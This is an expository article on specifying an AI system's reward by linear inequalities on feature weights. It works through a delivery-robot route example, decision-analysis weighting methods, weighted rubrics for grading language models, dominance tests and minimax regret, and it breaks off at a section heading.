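# Specifying an AI system's objective by constraints on weights instead of exact numbers

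## Reward functions as weighted features, and what a constraint on the weights says

A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes. An AI system plans or learns to collect as much reward as it can, so designers use the reward function to specify what the system is for. Most tasks have several aims, which designers usually combine in a weighted sum. They pick features, which are measurable properties of an outcome such as speed, safety or quietness, and score the outcome on each feature. They then multiply each score by a weight and add the results.

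People struggle to supply the weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, closeness to pedestrians, the number of lane changes and more. Both could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down the weights for "driving well". In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, which is slow. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found in a study with human participants that tuning weights by hand stayed labour-intensive even with a tool that eased the mental load.

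A designer who cannot say whether safety deserves a weight of 0.45 or 0.55 may still be sure that it matters at least as much as speed. This judgment is a linear inequality on the weights. It rules out some weight vectors, leaving the designer with a set of reward functions instead of one.

### The linear reward

Write φ for the list of feature scores and w for the list of weights. The linear reward is then

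r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

For example, a delivery robot might have to choose among three routes. Each route has a score between 0 and 1 on each of three features, and a higher score is always better.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Route A is fast and risky, route B is slow and safe, and route C does fairly well on all three features. With weights of 0.4 on speed, 0.4 on safety and 0.2 on quietness, route A has a reward of 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

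Research on robots that learn what people want, such as *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), still uses this form. One reason is that it can accommodate nonlinear preferences. If the first few decibels of noise hardly matter and the later ones matter a lot, the designer can build that curve into the quietness score without changing the sum. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, add that people can read a linear reward and that the geometry of weight constraints only works in a linear setting.

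*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) names two of the limits of this approach. Linear weights cannot enforce a strict priority, because as long as speed has any weight, a big enough gain in speed will outweigh a small loss of safety. They also cannot pick out certain compromises. Suppose only speed and safety mattered, and the robot had three routes, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on those features. Neither extreme route beats the middle one on both features, but no weights make the middle one best. If the weights sum to 1, the middle route always earns 0.4, while one of the extremes earns at least 0.5.

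### From routes to policies

A robot that acts over time makes a series of choices, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a policy π is the average total discounted reward from following it.

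When the reward is linear, this value takes a simple form, which Abbeel and Ng derive in three steps:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The second expression substitutes the definition of the reward. The third moves w outside the sum and the average, which is allowed because the weights stay the same at every step. This leaves μ(π), the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. Abbeel and Ng call these totals the policy's feature expectations.

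So n numbers are enough to value a policy, even a long, random and complicated one. Two policies with the same totals have the same value under every w. If a robot tosses a fair coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow, its totals are exactly halfway between theirs. The three routes above are therefore a small, representative example of the general problem. Each row of the table corresponds to a μ, and what holds for choosing among rows also holds for choosing among policies.

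### What a weight means

Doubling every weight doubles the value of every route but leaves their order unchanged. Only the ratios between weights, or geometrically the direction of w, affect the order. With n features there are therefore n − 1 numbers to find, as Shi and Knox note. The overall size of the weights is set by convention. In decision analysis, the field that studies how to structure choices with several objectives, weights are at least 0 and sum to 1, and the robot's weights will follow that convention.

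A weight also has meaning only relative to the range of its feature. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a UK government guide for policy analysts, illustrates this with the choice of a family car. Safety should get a low weight if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, even though most buyers would call it very important. The weight has to measure how much the difference between the worst and best options on that feature matters, which analysts call the swing.

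Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows how badly this can go. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three candidate cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst stretches each feature so that the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10, a difference of $200 fills the whole price scale. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, then wins with 7.0 points, although the Accord beats it on everything except price. Correcting each weight for the range of its feature brings the weight on price down from 0.7 to about 0.18, and the Accord comes out on top. For linear scores Monat's rule is that when a feature's range changes from R to r, its weight has to change by the factor r/R, after which one rescales all the weights to sum to 1. (People tend to adjust by less than this.)

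The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose a speed score of 1 stands for a ten-minute delivery and 0 for a thirty-minute one, and that A takes 10 minutes, C 14 and B 24. Under the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the total reward is 0.70 for C and 0.64 for B. If the designer then decides that 0 should stand for fifty minutes, the speed scores become 1.0 for A, 0.9 for C and 0.65 for B. With the same weights, the total reward is now 0.74 for C and 0.78 for B, so the robot switches to B although no route has changed. To keep the old trade-off, the weight on speed would have to double relative to the other two.

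Loose statements about weights depend on how the features are scaled, just as exact weights do. "Safety counts at least as much as speed" has to mean that moving from the worst to the best safety score is worth at least as much as moving from the worst to the best speed score. If the safety scores are doubled, the same opinion becomes "safety counts at least half as much as speed". A designer who collects such statements without telling people what the ends of each scale stand for does not know what tradeoff those people agreed to.

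### Five kinds of statement

In *Preference Programming*, a survey of decision methods that work with incomplete information about preferences, Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) list five common types of statement about weights, and credit the list to Kim and Ahn. In the examples below, w₁ is the weight on speed, w₂ on safety and w₃ on quietness. The last row adds a fourth feature, battery life, with weight w₄.

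| Kind of statement | Inequality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ranking | wᵢ ≥ wⱼ | Safety counts at least as much as speed: w₂ ≥ w₁ |
| Strict ranking | wᵢ − wⱼ ≥ α | Safety's weight exceeds speed's by at least 0.1: w₂ − w₁ ≥ 0.1 |
| Ranking with multiples | wᵢ ≥ αwⱼ | Speed counts at least twice as much as quietness: w₁ ≥ 2w₃ |
| Interval | α ≤ wᵢ ≤ α + ε | Quietness has a weight between 0.1 and 0.2: 0.1 ≤ w₃ ≤ 0.2 |
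| Ranking of differences | wᵢ − wⱼ ≥ wₖ − wₗ | Safety outweighs speed by at least as much as quietness outweighs battery life: w₂ − w₁ ≥ w₃ − w₄ |

"At most twice as much" is also a ranking with multiples. If safety counts at most twice as much as speed, then the weight on speed (w₁) is at least half the weight on safety (w₂), or w₁ ≥ 0.5w₂. Strict rankings and intervals contain a number that only makes sense once the weights sum to 1, since a margin of 0.1 is large or small depending on the total. Whether the other three kinds of statement are true doesn't depend on the total, which probably makes them safer to use with someone who has never heard of normalisation.

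All five inequalities are linear, so each one restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary, where the inequality becomes an equality. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. The weights that satisfy several inequalities at once form a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and no dents. It has no dents because any mixture of two weight vectors that satisfy a linear inequality also satisfies it.

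The boundaries of the set are exact. Salo and Hämäläinen prefer the word "incomplete" to "imprecise" for this reason. A person who gives a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for a weight has stated two exact numbers but has not given the further information that would shrink the set.

Some natural statements fall outside the scheme. For example, "The most important feature is either speed or safety" allows the weights (0.46, 0.10, 0.44) and (0.10, 0.46, 0.44) but rules out the point halfway between them, (0.28, 0.28, 0.44), where quietness has the largest weight. Salo and Hämäläinen describe a method that accepts such statements, but the resulting sets of allowed weights may not be convex, as in this example.

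### The robot's admissible set

The robot's user makes two statements. Safety counts at least as much as speed, and speed counts at least twice as much as quietness. With the convention on weights, this gives

w₂ ≥ w₁,  w₁ ≥ 2w₃,  w₃ ≥ 0,  w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

(The other two weights cannot be negative either, but that already follows.) Because the weights sum to 1, the space of all weight vectors is a flat triangle whose corners put the whole weight on one feature. Three boundaries cross it, and the admissible set is the smaller triangle that they enclose. Each of its corners lies where two of the boundaries meet:

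- If w₂ = w₁ and w₁ = 2w₃, the weights stand in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, which gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).
- If w₂ = w₁ and w₃ = 0, speed and safety share the weight equally, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0).
- If w₁ = 2w₃ and w₃ = 0, speed and quietness both get nothing, which gives (0, 1, 0).

The small triangle has a tenth of the area of the large one, so two rather mild statements have ruled out nine tenths of the possible weight vectors. The remaining vectors still vary widely, with safety weighted anywhere from 0.4 to 1, speed from 0 to 0.5, and quietness from 0 to 0.2.

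The value of each route at the three corners is as follows.

| Route | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The table's three columns, one for each corner, are enough to cover infinitely many reward functions. Every admissible weight vector is a mixture of the corners, and value is linear in the weights, so a route's value under that vector is the same mixture of its values at the corners. Its highest and lowest values over the whole set therefore appear in its row. The difference in value between two routes is also linear in the weights. Route A has a lower value than both B and C at every corner, so it has a lower value than both under every admissible weight vector (decision analysts say that B and C each dominate it), and the robot can drop A without asking the user anything more.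 The user's statements don't determine whether B or C is better, because C has the higher value at the first two corners and B has a much higher value at the third.

With three features, one can find the corners by hand. Ahn (2015), in *Extreme point-based multi-attribute decision analysis with incomplete information*, gives a simple procedure that covers the widely used kinds of statement, though not every kind. Listing the corners is infeasible in large planning problems. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, treat the reward of each state-action pair as an unknown. They describe the admissible rewards by a system of inequalities, Cr ≤ d, which defines the same kind of polytope in far more dimensions. Their algorithm generates the constraints it needs as it runs.

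The set of allowed weights can also be empty. If the robot's user also said that quietness counts at least as much as safety, the three statements would force every weight to 0, and the weights could not sum to 1. Salo and Hämäläinen describe two ways of handling this. The analyst can collect all the statements first and then ask the person to revise or withdraw some until the rest agree, which risks losing the ones the person was surest of. Or, before each new question, the analyst can show the person what their earlier answers imply. The robot's user would see that quietness can have a weight of at most 0.2 and safety at least 0.4, so they would know before making the new statement that it would contradict what they had already said.

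### Constraints from comparisons and from behaviour

People need not talk about weights at all. Someone who says that outcome a is at least as good as outcome b has said that w·φ(a) ≥ w·φ(b), which is the same as

w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) ≥ 0

The difference between the two score lists is a fixed list of numbers, so a preference between two routes adds another linear inequality, which makes another flat cut. If the robot's user preferred C to B, the difference would be (0.5, −0.3, −0.1) and the constraint would be 0.5w₁ ≥ 0.3w₂ + 0.1w₃. The corner (0, 1, 0) violates this constraint, so the cut would remove that end of the triangle.

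A constraint on the weights can also be translated into a preference between two outcomes. "Safety counts at least as much as speed" amounts to preferring an imaginary route with scores (0, 1, 0) to one with scores (1, 0, 0). "Speed counts at least twice as much as quietness" amounts to preferring (0.5, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Shi and Knox construct pairs of hypothetical outcomes so that a person's answer cuts the set of possible weights where they want it cut. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) applies the translation to whole policies by turning each statement that one policy is better than another into an inequality on the reward. A linear program then either finds a reward that satisfies all the inequalities or shows that none exists.

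Behaviour can replace answers if we assume that the person acts well by their own standards. A user who always sends the robot along B has in effect preferred B to both A and C. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the general set of reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal, and found that it is typically large. They then used rules of thumb to pick one reward function from the set, and much of the disagreement over weight constraints is about whether to take that last step.

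### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than its use in AI and was first developed for probabilities. An expected utility is also a weighted sum, and its weights are probabilities, which are never negative and sum to 1. Because a decision maker's probabilities are difficult to measure precisely, Fishburn's *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* (1965) used inequalities and bounds instead of exact values, and examined how far these could rank the available strategies, even if only partially.

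Over the next decades, decision analysts applied the approach to preferences. Weber's *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (1985) asked people to judge hypothetical alternatives as wholes and derived the set of utility functions consistent with their answers. Salo and Hämäläinen's *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements* (1992) let people give ranges for the relative importance of features and used linear programming to compute what followed for each alternative. Narrower ranges gave more definite conclusions. By 2004, when the two surveyed the field, there were software tools and applications to energy policy, traffic planning and nuclear emergencies.

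There was also early work on planning over time. White and El-Deib's *Parameter Imprecision in Finite State, Finite Action Dynamic Programs* (1986) studied an MDP whose reward depends on a parameter known only to lie in some set, and looked for every strategy that is optimal for some possible value of the parameter. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000) put upper and lower bounds on both rewards and transition probabilities. Both papers took the uncertainty about the reward as given. In a paper first presented in 2009, Regan and Boutilier instead reduced it by asking the user questions, which they chose by how much the answers might matter for the decision. Later work on learning rewards from people's comparisons has much the same structure.

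None of this determines whether the robot should take B or C, and there are four competing views on what it should do. The first is that the designer should still seek exact weights, because a single set of numbers is simple to optimise and check, and is often good enough. The second is that the robot should consider every weight vector that satisfies the constraints and choose the route with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best alternative, a rule called minimax regret. The third is that the set of weight vectors is provisional, and the system should narrow it by asking well-chosen questions or assign probabilities over it. The fourth is that exact weights do not always exist. If the user's preferences go no further than the two statements, then the set is the objective, and the user did not already have B or C in mind as the answer.

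## The case for asking for one set of numbers

The delivery robot has to take some route, and its choice implies a trade-off even if nobody has thought about it. If it takes route B instead of route C, it acts as if C's extra speed were worth no more than the safety and quietness lost by taking C. The case for exact weights starts with the point that the robot will make some trade-off anyway, so the designer may as well choose it and write it down.

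Other people can check a single set of weights. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, scores each spreadsheet on up to 129 criteria. When all 129 apply, the accuracy of the final calculation carries 10.36% of the total weight and the file extension 0.08%. Anyone who disagrees with these weights can point to the number they would change. Goodwin (2019) argues in *Supporting multiattribute decisions in scenario planning* that structured decision methods in general leave "a documented and defensible rationale" for the choice.

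Exact weights are also easy to use. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, uses a single number as the reward at each step. With one weight vector, the designer can use any standard algorithm. A set of weight vectors gives a range of values for each policy, so the designer also needs a rule for choosing between policies, and usually more computation.

### Getting the numbers

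Decision analysts have spent decades working out how to ask people for weights. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describes several procedures, four of which would suit the robot's user.

The simplest way to get one set of numbers is direct rating. The user divides 100 points among speed, safety and quietness, or gives whatever numbers seem right, and the analyst divides each number by the total. This takes a minute, but the user can answer without thinking about how much each feature varies.

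In SMART, the simple multiattribute rating technique, the user ranks features by how important it is to improve each one from its worst level to its best. The user then gives the least important improvement 10 points and scores the others from 10 upwards. If quietness gets 10, speed 30 and safety 50, dividing each score by the total of 90 gives weights of 0.111, 0.333 and 0.556. Early versions of SMART were vague about ranges, and Edwards and Barron (1994) corrected this in *SMARTS and SMARTER* by explicitly tying importance to the range of each feature.

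Swing weighting asks the user how much it matters to move each feature from its worst score to its best, starting with the most important feature. Suppose that the worst scores for a delivery robot stand for a thirty-minute delivery, a busy road and a street full of bedrooms, and the best for a ten-minute delivery, footpaths all the way and nobody within earshot. The analyst asks the user to imagine a delivery with all three worst scores and choose one to raise to its best. The user wants the robot off the road, so safety gets 100 points. Given the same choice between the other two, the user picks the ten-minute delivery and values it at about 60 points, compared with 100 for safety. The user then gives 20 points to sparing the people in the bedrooms.

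The points add up to 180, so the weights are 0.333 on speed, 0.556 on safety and 0.111 on quietness. These weights satisfy both of the user's earlier statements. Route B gets 0.722 and route C gets 0.711, so the robot takes B by a narrow margin.

Trade-off questions avoid the word "importance". The analyst describes two imaginary routes that differ on only two features, and the user adjusts one feature until both routes seem equally good. Say the first route has a safety score of 1 and a speed score of 0, and the second has a speed score of 1. The user lowers the second route's safety score and stops at 0.4. Then w₂ = w₁ + 0.4w₂, so w₁ = 0.6w₂. Next, the user judges a perfectly quiet route that takes thirty minutes to be as good as an equally safe but noisy one that takes a little over twenty-three. The noisy route's speed score is one third, so w₃ = w₁/3. These two equations, together with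 the rule that the weights sum to 1, determine the three weights, which are the same as before.

This procedure requires more from everyone. The analyst has to know the ranking beforehand; otherwise, the user may want to push a feature past the end of its scale. The analyst also needs to know how scores behave across the whole range, because the answers fall in the middle.

The three sets of weights agree here because the example was built that way. Real answers often differ between methods. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* that the answers also shift depending on which feature the analyst builds the trade-off questions around.

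### When the user will only give a ranking

Some people will rank safety first, then speed, then quietness, but refuse to give exact weights. For them, Edwards and Barron proposed SMARTER, a version of SMART that needs only the ranking. They defended it as a "heroic approximation". In Goodwin's account, the idea is that simpler questions get more reliable answers, which is likely to outweigh the inaccuracy of a cruder model.

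SMARTER turns the ranking into rank-order centroid weights. With n features, the feature ranked k-th gets the weight

w₍ₖ₎ = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

For three features this gives

- safety: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611
- speed: (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278
- quietness: (1/3)/3 = 0.111

The weight vectors that respect the ranking form a triangle. At one corner safety has all the weight, at another safety and speed have half each, and at the third all three features have a third each. The formula averages these corners to find the triangle's centre of gravity, which gives the three weights above. With these weights B scores 0.761 and C scores 0.706.

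*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* points out that the same idea works for other kinds of partial information about weights. Besides the ranking, the robot's user said that speed counts at least twice as much as quietness. The weights that satisfy both statements form a smaller triangle, whose centre is 0.633 for safety, 0.300 for speed and 0.067 for quietness. With these weights, B scores 0.763 and C scores 0.717.

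There are other ways to turn a ranking into weights. Rank-sum weights give the three features 3, 2 and 1 points, and rank-reciprocal weights give them 1, 1/2 and 1/3. An analyst in a hurry can ignore the ranking and use equal weights.

| Method | Speed | Safety | Quietness | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.278 | 0.611 | 0.111 | 0.761 | 0.706 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.273 | 0.545 | 0.182 | 0.736 | 0.691 |
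| Rank sum | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.633 | 0.667 |

Equal weights put C first but violate the user's second statement, because they give speed and quietness the same weight. Rank-reciprocal weights put B first but also violate that statement. Rank-sum weights satisfy both statements and produce an exact tie.

The choice of formula can matter, and researchers disagree about which is best. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found centroid weights the most accurate of three formulas, whereas *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* found that the sum reciprocal method came closest to weights elicited from real people. Goodwin suggests that part of the disagreement is about how people would have given exact weights. Centroid weights do better if people would have divided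 100 points among the features, and rank-sum weights do better if they would have given the top feature 100 points and scored the rest freely, as in swing weighting.

### Dawes's defence of crude weights

If rough weights lead to good decisions, it matters less that nobody can justify exact ones. The classic argument for rough weights is in the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which considers predictions such as a student's grades in graduate school. Research had already shown that a weighted sum of a few measurements predicts such things better than expert intuition when the weights are fitted to data. Dawes presented evidence that weighted sums beat intuition even when the weights aren't fitted, and called equal weights ["quite robust"](Dawes) for making these predictions.

 

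*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells the example of a formula that predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. On this view, the person's main contribution is to pick the right features and say which direction is good for each.

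The argument only partly applies to the robot. Crude weights do well when features tend to rise and fall together, because an option that is good under one weighting is then good under most others. Among the robot's routes, the fastest is the least safe and the safest is the slowest, so moving weight between speed and safety changes which route is best. Predictions can also be checked against what happened, whereas no later event shows whether the user should have preferred B.

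### Weighted rubrics for language models

Developers of language models now use weighted sums on a large scale, as scoring rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, each with a weight. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total weight of those criteria, usually divided by the maximum possible. This is a linear reward whose features are mostly yes-or-no questions.

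HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests medical answers in 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding won't stop. An answer earns 10 points for saying to call for help in the first sentence or two, 8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor and 7 for mentioning fluids. It loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. The graded answer mentioned fluids but not the call for help or the dosing, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25. Leaving out the call for help made a 20-point difference, which is a strong and visible judgment about what matters.

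In other rubrics, the weights start as words. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers labelled each criterion as nice to have, minor, major or critical, and these labels became weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10. At least four bankers worked on each task and had to agree on the criteria and weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models as well as to test them. A language model wrote the criteria and labelled them essential, important, optional or pitfall, and the researchers converted the labels by hand to 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

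Several of these projects tested whether the weights mattered, and often they made little difference. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels, the trained model scored 38.8% on a sample of HealthBench, against 37.2% with them. Their best results overall came from giving the judge the whole rubric and having it choose a single score, with no fixed sum. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to behave safely, compared weights that the judge wrote for each task with one fixed set. The fixed set did about as well, scoring 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, so the researchers kept it. Lau and colleagues re-scored nine models with equal weights, a flatter scale of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and a steeper one of 1, 9, 25 and 100. The top model stayed first every time, and no model moved by more than one place.

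Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Not All Criteria Matter*. In their example, a rubric with equal weights scores a wrong answer about the capital of France above the right one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. They instead have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and judge only which is more important. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict counts only if it is the same both times. They record each verdict as a fixed ratio, such as 2 to 1, and compute the weights that best fit all the ratios, a technique borrowed from decision analysis. If the verdicts contradict each other too much, the model reviews them.

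On six benchmarks, these weights were more accurate than equal weights at predicting which of two answers people preferred. On a test of following precise instructions, for example, they were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for equal weights. Asking the model for numerical weights directly helped little, and on two benchmarks it did worse than equal weights. A small model trained with the new weights also did better than one trained with equal weights, with a win rate of 23.5% against 19.1% on a standard comparison test that corrects for length.

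These results are probably compatible. The bankers' rubrics average 150 criteria per task, and a strong model is likely to do better on most kinds of criteria at once, which is when Dawes's argument works. In a short rubric with equal weights, two trivial criteria can count for more than the essential one. Yang and colleagues got stable results for any fixed ratio of 2 or more, so the order of the criteria mattered much more than the exact numbers attached to it.

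*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a rubric's weights as testable claims about the importance of its criteria. One test is whether the weights rank the criteria as a panel of experts would. Another is how much of the score an answer keeps after failing a single essential criterion. With ten equally weighted criteria, it keeps 90%, which is a concern when grading medical advice.

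### False precision

The main objection to using one set of numbers is that they look more precise than what the user said. The user only ranked three features, but the robot's configuration file now contains a weight of 0.611. Someone who reads the file later can't tell whether that weight came from a careful interview or a formula. Salo and Hämäläinen add that people who have to specify more than they feel confident about may distrust the results.

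Defenders of exact weights reply that an analyst can expose the problem with sensitivity analysis, by varying the weights within plausible limits and checking whether the recommendation changes. If we start from the centroid weights, hold quietness at 0.111 and move weight from safety to speed, Route C overtakes B once the weight on speed passes 0.347. The user's two statements allow that weight to be as high as 0.444, so they don't establish that B is best. The recommendation from the swing weights is even more fragile, because C would have won if the user had answered 65 instead of "about 60".

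An analyst who reports this along with the weights has not misled anyone. The robot can take B today, and the user knows which answer to reconsider. But the analyst needs limits on how far to vary the weights, and the obvious limits are the user's own statements. Checking every weight vector that satisfies those statements means examining the whole admissible set. If the best route changes within that set, the analyst can no longer use the single set of numbers to explain why the robot should take B.

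## The case for keeping every admissible weight and limiting the worst loss

An analyst who replaces the user's two statements with a single weight vector adds information the user never gave. Preference programming avoids this by working with the whole admissible set. As Salo and Hämäläinen describe it, the analyst first learns as much about the user's preferences as is reasonable. If that does not single out an option, the analyst applies a decision rule to what is known. Regan and Boutilier took the same approach to MDPs whose reward is only partly known.

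Supporters of this view prefer a guarantee to a best guess. Nobody knows which admissible weights the user would settle on after long thought, but the robot can choose a route that, under any of these weights, falls short of the best route for those weights by at most a known amount.

### Testing for dominance

Some comparisons need no decision rule. B and C both dominate A, as the values at the three corners of the admissible set showed. When there are too many corners to list, the analyst can search directly for the admissible weights that are worst for B in a comparison with A:

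minimise w·(φ(B) − φ(A))
subject to w₂ ≥ w₁, w₁ ≥ 2w₃, w₃ ≥ 0, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns. The minimum is 0.05, at the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). Since it is above zero, B is better than A under every admissible weight vector. The same program gives a minimum of 0.15 for C against A, −0.10 for B against C, and −0.30 for C against B, so neither B nor C dominates the other.

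Every linear program has a dual, a second program that reaches the same answer from the other side. Here the dual provides a short proof of dominance that anyone can check. Write each constraint as a list of numbers whose product with w cannot be negative:

- safety over speed: (−1, 1, 0)
- speed over twice quietness: (1, 0, −2)
- quietness not negative: (0, 0, 1)

The difference in scores between B and A is (−0.7, 0.8, 0.3), and it is a sum of these lists with non-negative multipliers:

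φ(B) − φ(A) = 0.8 × (−1, 1, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 0, −2) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1)

Multiplying both sides by w gives

w·φ(B) − w·φ(A) = 0.8(w₂ − w₁) + 0.1(w₁ − 2w₃) + 0.5w₃

If the user's statements are true, no term on the right can be negative, so B is at least as good as A. The same argument shows that C is at least as good as A, with multipliers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. It does not show that B is at least as good as C, because the only multipliers that work are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.3, and two of them are negative.

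*A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) shows that the test never misses a case of dominance. If no non-negative combination exists, some admissible weights reverse the comparison. The result also covers utility functions that include products of features, where n features can require 2ⁿ − 1 unknown coefficients. Constraints that contain a fixed number can be rewritten to fit the scheme. Because the weights sum to 1, w₃ ≤ 0.2 is the same as 0.2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) − w₃ ≥ 0, which has the coefficient list (0.2, 0.2, −0.8).

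The multipliers help the analyst see which statements a conclusion depends on. The analyst can also write B − A as 0.7 times "safety over speed", plus 0.1 of safety and 0.3 of quietness. This version doesn't use the comparison between speed and quietness, so the user could withdraw that statement and A would still be ruled out. Without "safety over speed", however, all the weight could go on speed, and A would be the best route.

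If the user had said nothing, the only constraint would be that no weight is negative. Dominance would then mean being at least as good on every feature, which economists call Pareto dominance, and none of the three routes would dominate another. Each statement from the user makes more comparisons possible. *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) gives the example of someone who would give up one unit of a second objective to gain three of the first, and so prefers (3, −1) to (0, 0). They must also prefer (7, −2) to (0, 0), because it doubles this trade and adds one more unit of the first objective. Most optimisation methods for several objectives still assume Pareto dominance, and *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones* (2026) extends some of them to dominance that also uses stated trade-offs.

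Later statements cannot overturn a dominance result, because they only shrink the admissible set. Salo and Hämäläinen therefore recommend the dominance test as a first filter when there are many options. Even vague statements may eliminate most of them, and the person can save their effort for the few that remain.

### Minimax regret and maximin

To choose between B and C without further questions, the robot needs a decision rule. Let W be the admissible set. The regret of a route x under the weights w is the value lost by taking x instead of the best route:

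R(x, w) = max over y of w·φ(y) − w·φ(x)

The maximum regret of x is its regret under the admissible weights that are worst for it:

MR(x) = max over w in W of R(x, w)

Minimax regret picks the route whose maximum regret is smallest:

MMR = min over x of MR(x)

Regan and Boutilier trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it but did not endorse it. One can read the rule as a game in which the robot picks a route, and then an adversary picks the admissible weights and a rival route that make the robot's choice look worst.

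Checking the corners of W is again enough. The regret of a route is the largest of several linear functions of the weights, so it is convex and its maximum is at a corner. The table gives the regret of each route at the three corners, along with its lowest value over the whole set.

| Route | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Maximum regret | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
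| B | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Minimax regret selects B. The user's weights may favor C, but then C is better by at most 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the value of raising all three features from 0 to 1. C could be worse than B by 0.30. The 0.10 bound does not depend on whether the user would have answered 60 or 65, whereas B's narrow win under the swing weights does.

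Maximin scores each route by its lowest possible value, regardless of the other routes. This value is 0.70 for C and 0.64 for B, so maximin selects C.

*Dominance Measuring Methods within MAVT/MAUT with Imprecise Information concerning Decision-Makers' Preferences* (Jimenez-Martín, Mateos and Sabio) lists two more classical rules. Maximax picks the option with the highest possible value, which is B (1.00, against 0.75 for C). The central value rule picks the option whose range of values has the highest midpoint, which is also B (0.82, against 0.725 for C).

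Their review also reports simulations in which researchers drew "true" weights at random, gave each rule only partial information about them, and counted how often it picked the best option under those weights. When the information consisted of intervals, all four classical rules did worse than a newer method that scores each option by how far it beats, or loses to, each of the others. When the information was a ranking of the features, this newer method and rank-order centroid weights did best. Salo and Hämäläinen mention earlier simulations in which the central value rule and similar rules had the smallest average loss. They suspect that the set-up helped these rules, because the intervals extended equally far on both sides of the true weights, which favours any rule that aims for the middle.

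These results count against minimax regret if the aim is to be right as often as possible. Its defenders aim instead to limit how bad a wrong choice can be, which a count of correct choices does not measure.

### Is maximin too cautious?

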